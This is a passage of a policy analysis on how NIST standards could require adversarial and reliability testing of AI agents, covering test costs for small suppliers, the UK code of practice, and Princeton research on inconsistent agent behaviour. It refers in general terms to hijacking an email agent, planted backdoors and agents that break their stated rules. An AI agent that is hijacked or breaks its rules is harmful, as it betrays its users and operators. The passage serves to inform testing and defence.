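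For AI agents, the standard would also have to specify how often a repeated attack must succeed to count. An attack that succeeds once and then fails 50 times may still matter if an attacker can send thousands of emails, but a certifier needs a rule before testing begins to avoid disputes over the result.

The objection that red-team exercises are hard to repeat is a good reason not to treat one unsuccessful exercise like a pass on a fixed test, but it does not justify certifying a product without looking for attacks.

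### Cost, small firms and voluntary standards

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on the security of AI agents. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Trade associations generally wanted voluntary, risk-based guidance that did not prescribe particular methods. One of them, ACT | The App Association, warned that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources could shut out small developers.

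Wallsten and Oh Lam write that ACT was the only commenter to raise the effect on competition directly. But TechNet, discussing how to identify agents, also warns in its letter that expensive certificates, licence fees and proprietary registries could keep start-ups and open-source projects out of the market and so reduce competition.

The concern is reasonable, because an attack test costs about the same however many customers the supplier has. The test of the email agent described earlier took 320 hours, which would cost $53,000 at $150 an hour plus $5,000 for tools. A supplier with 100,000 customers would pay 53 cents per customer, while one with 1,000 would pay $53. Both would have to pay again after a major change to the product.

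Exempting small suppliers would be a mistake. An attacker who wants bank statements doesn't care about the size of the company that built the agent, and may prefer a small company if its products get less testing. It makes more sense to base the requirement on what the agent can do. TechNet contrasts an agent that drafts marketing copy with one that can start financial transactions or change a company's live databases. Under this rule, a two-person company selling a payment agent would need a serious attack test, while a large company selling a copywriting tool might not.

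Organisations can spend less on adversarial testing by sharing tools and tests. Hugging Face asked for guidance on how organisations with small budgets can use shared tools and community platforms. TechNet similarly argued for open-source evaluation software, citing the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Small suppliers that use the same model and email software could also split the cost of an attack test of those components. Each would still have to test whatever it had added, because the permissions and tools around a model can create weaknesses that the shared test would miss.

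The British government compromised on who should do the testing. After a 2024 call for views on the cyber security of AI, it published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. Under the code, developers and operators *shall* test their systems for security, but only *should* use independent testers. ETSI later kept this distinction in its European standard. A small supplier can comply by using its own staff, which keeps the cost down. But its customers depend on testers who may be reluctant to embarrass their employer, so they need a report detailed enough to show how thorough the testing was.

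Making a standard voluntary helps small firms less than the trade associations suggest, because a supplier has little choice if it can't get insurance or government contracts without following the standard. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that courts are likely to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and that government buyers and insurers are likely to build it into their requirements. The Box Commons says that some insurers already use evaluation results to set premiums for companies that operate AI.

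Leaving attack tests out of a standard would also matter more if courts treated the standard this way. Like Ohio's law on data breaches, such rulings would give companies less reason to do anything the standard omits. NIST should therefore write its voluntary guidance assuming that many firms will eventually have to follow it.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's official summary of the comments on AI agents, reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established cybersecurity practices still matter but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The summary records these requests but does not commit NIST to requiring attack tests or settle who should pay for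 what.

### Failures that need no attacker

Another objection is that attackers get too much attention. In its request for comments on agents, NIST named three kinds of risk: attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and models that threaten security although nobody has compromised them. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concentrates on the third. An airline's agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two is not enforcing the airline's policy, even though nobody has attacked it.

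The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025 the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their reliability improved only slightly. Larger models could even be less consistent, because they had more ways of approaching a task. The researchers recommend several kinds of test:

- Run each task several times. They used five runs.
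- Reword the request without changing its meaning, alter the format of the data, and make some of the agent's tools fail.
- Ask the agent how confident it is and compare the answer with how often it is right.
- Write down what the agent must never do, then record how often it breaks these rules and how much harm results.

Most of these tests can run automatically, and another laboratory can repeat them. A company with little money might well start here. But a small number of runs can miss failures. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of completing five runs without breaking it. The researchers think that agents acting alone in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. Showing a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000.

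Reliability tests can't replace attack tests, because the predictability that makes an agent reliable may also make it easier to attack. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a March comment on benchmarks by Princeton University researchers, compares agents that have the same accuracy but fail in different patterns. It argues that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is better than one that fails at random, since its owner can identify those tasks and keep the agent away from them. But an attacker who finds the tasks first would also prefer the predictable agent, because it fails on them every time.

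The researchers ask CAISI to include reliability tests "alongside adversarial security". Doing the reliability tests first may have some benefit, because if harmless rewording already changes what an agent does, both attackers and testers have an obvious place to start.

The Box Commons raises a different kind of ordinary failure. An agent can pass every security test and still mishandle a conversation with a user in crisis, or fail to reveal that it is a machine. Hiring more attackers would not necessarily expose either problem, since the users involved may not be trying to cause one. If a product's main dangers are of this kind, the company should probably spend most of its testing budget on realistic conversations and experts who can recognise a bad response.

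TechNet takes the argument from ordinary use too far in one passage of its 2026 letter. It suggests using data on how people use agents so that security controls reflect actual use instead of "hypothetical worst cases". Such data would be valuable for preventing accidents, such as errors caused by badly formatted invoices, but a company that designed its email agent's defences around a year of customers' messages might learn nothing about hijacking.

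The Princeton researchers also ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures alongside average performance. The benchmark draft already describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. Reporting these would make ordinary evaluations more informative, as long as readers do not mistake the worst result in a sample for the worst an attacker could cause.
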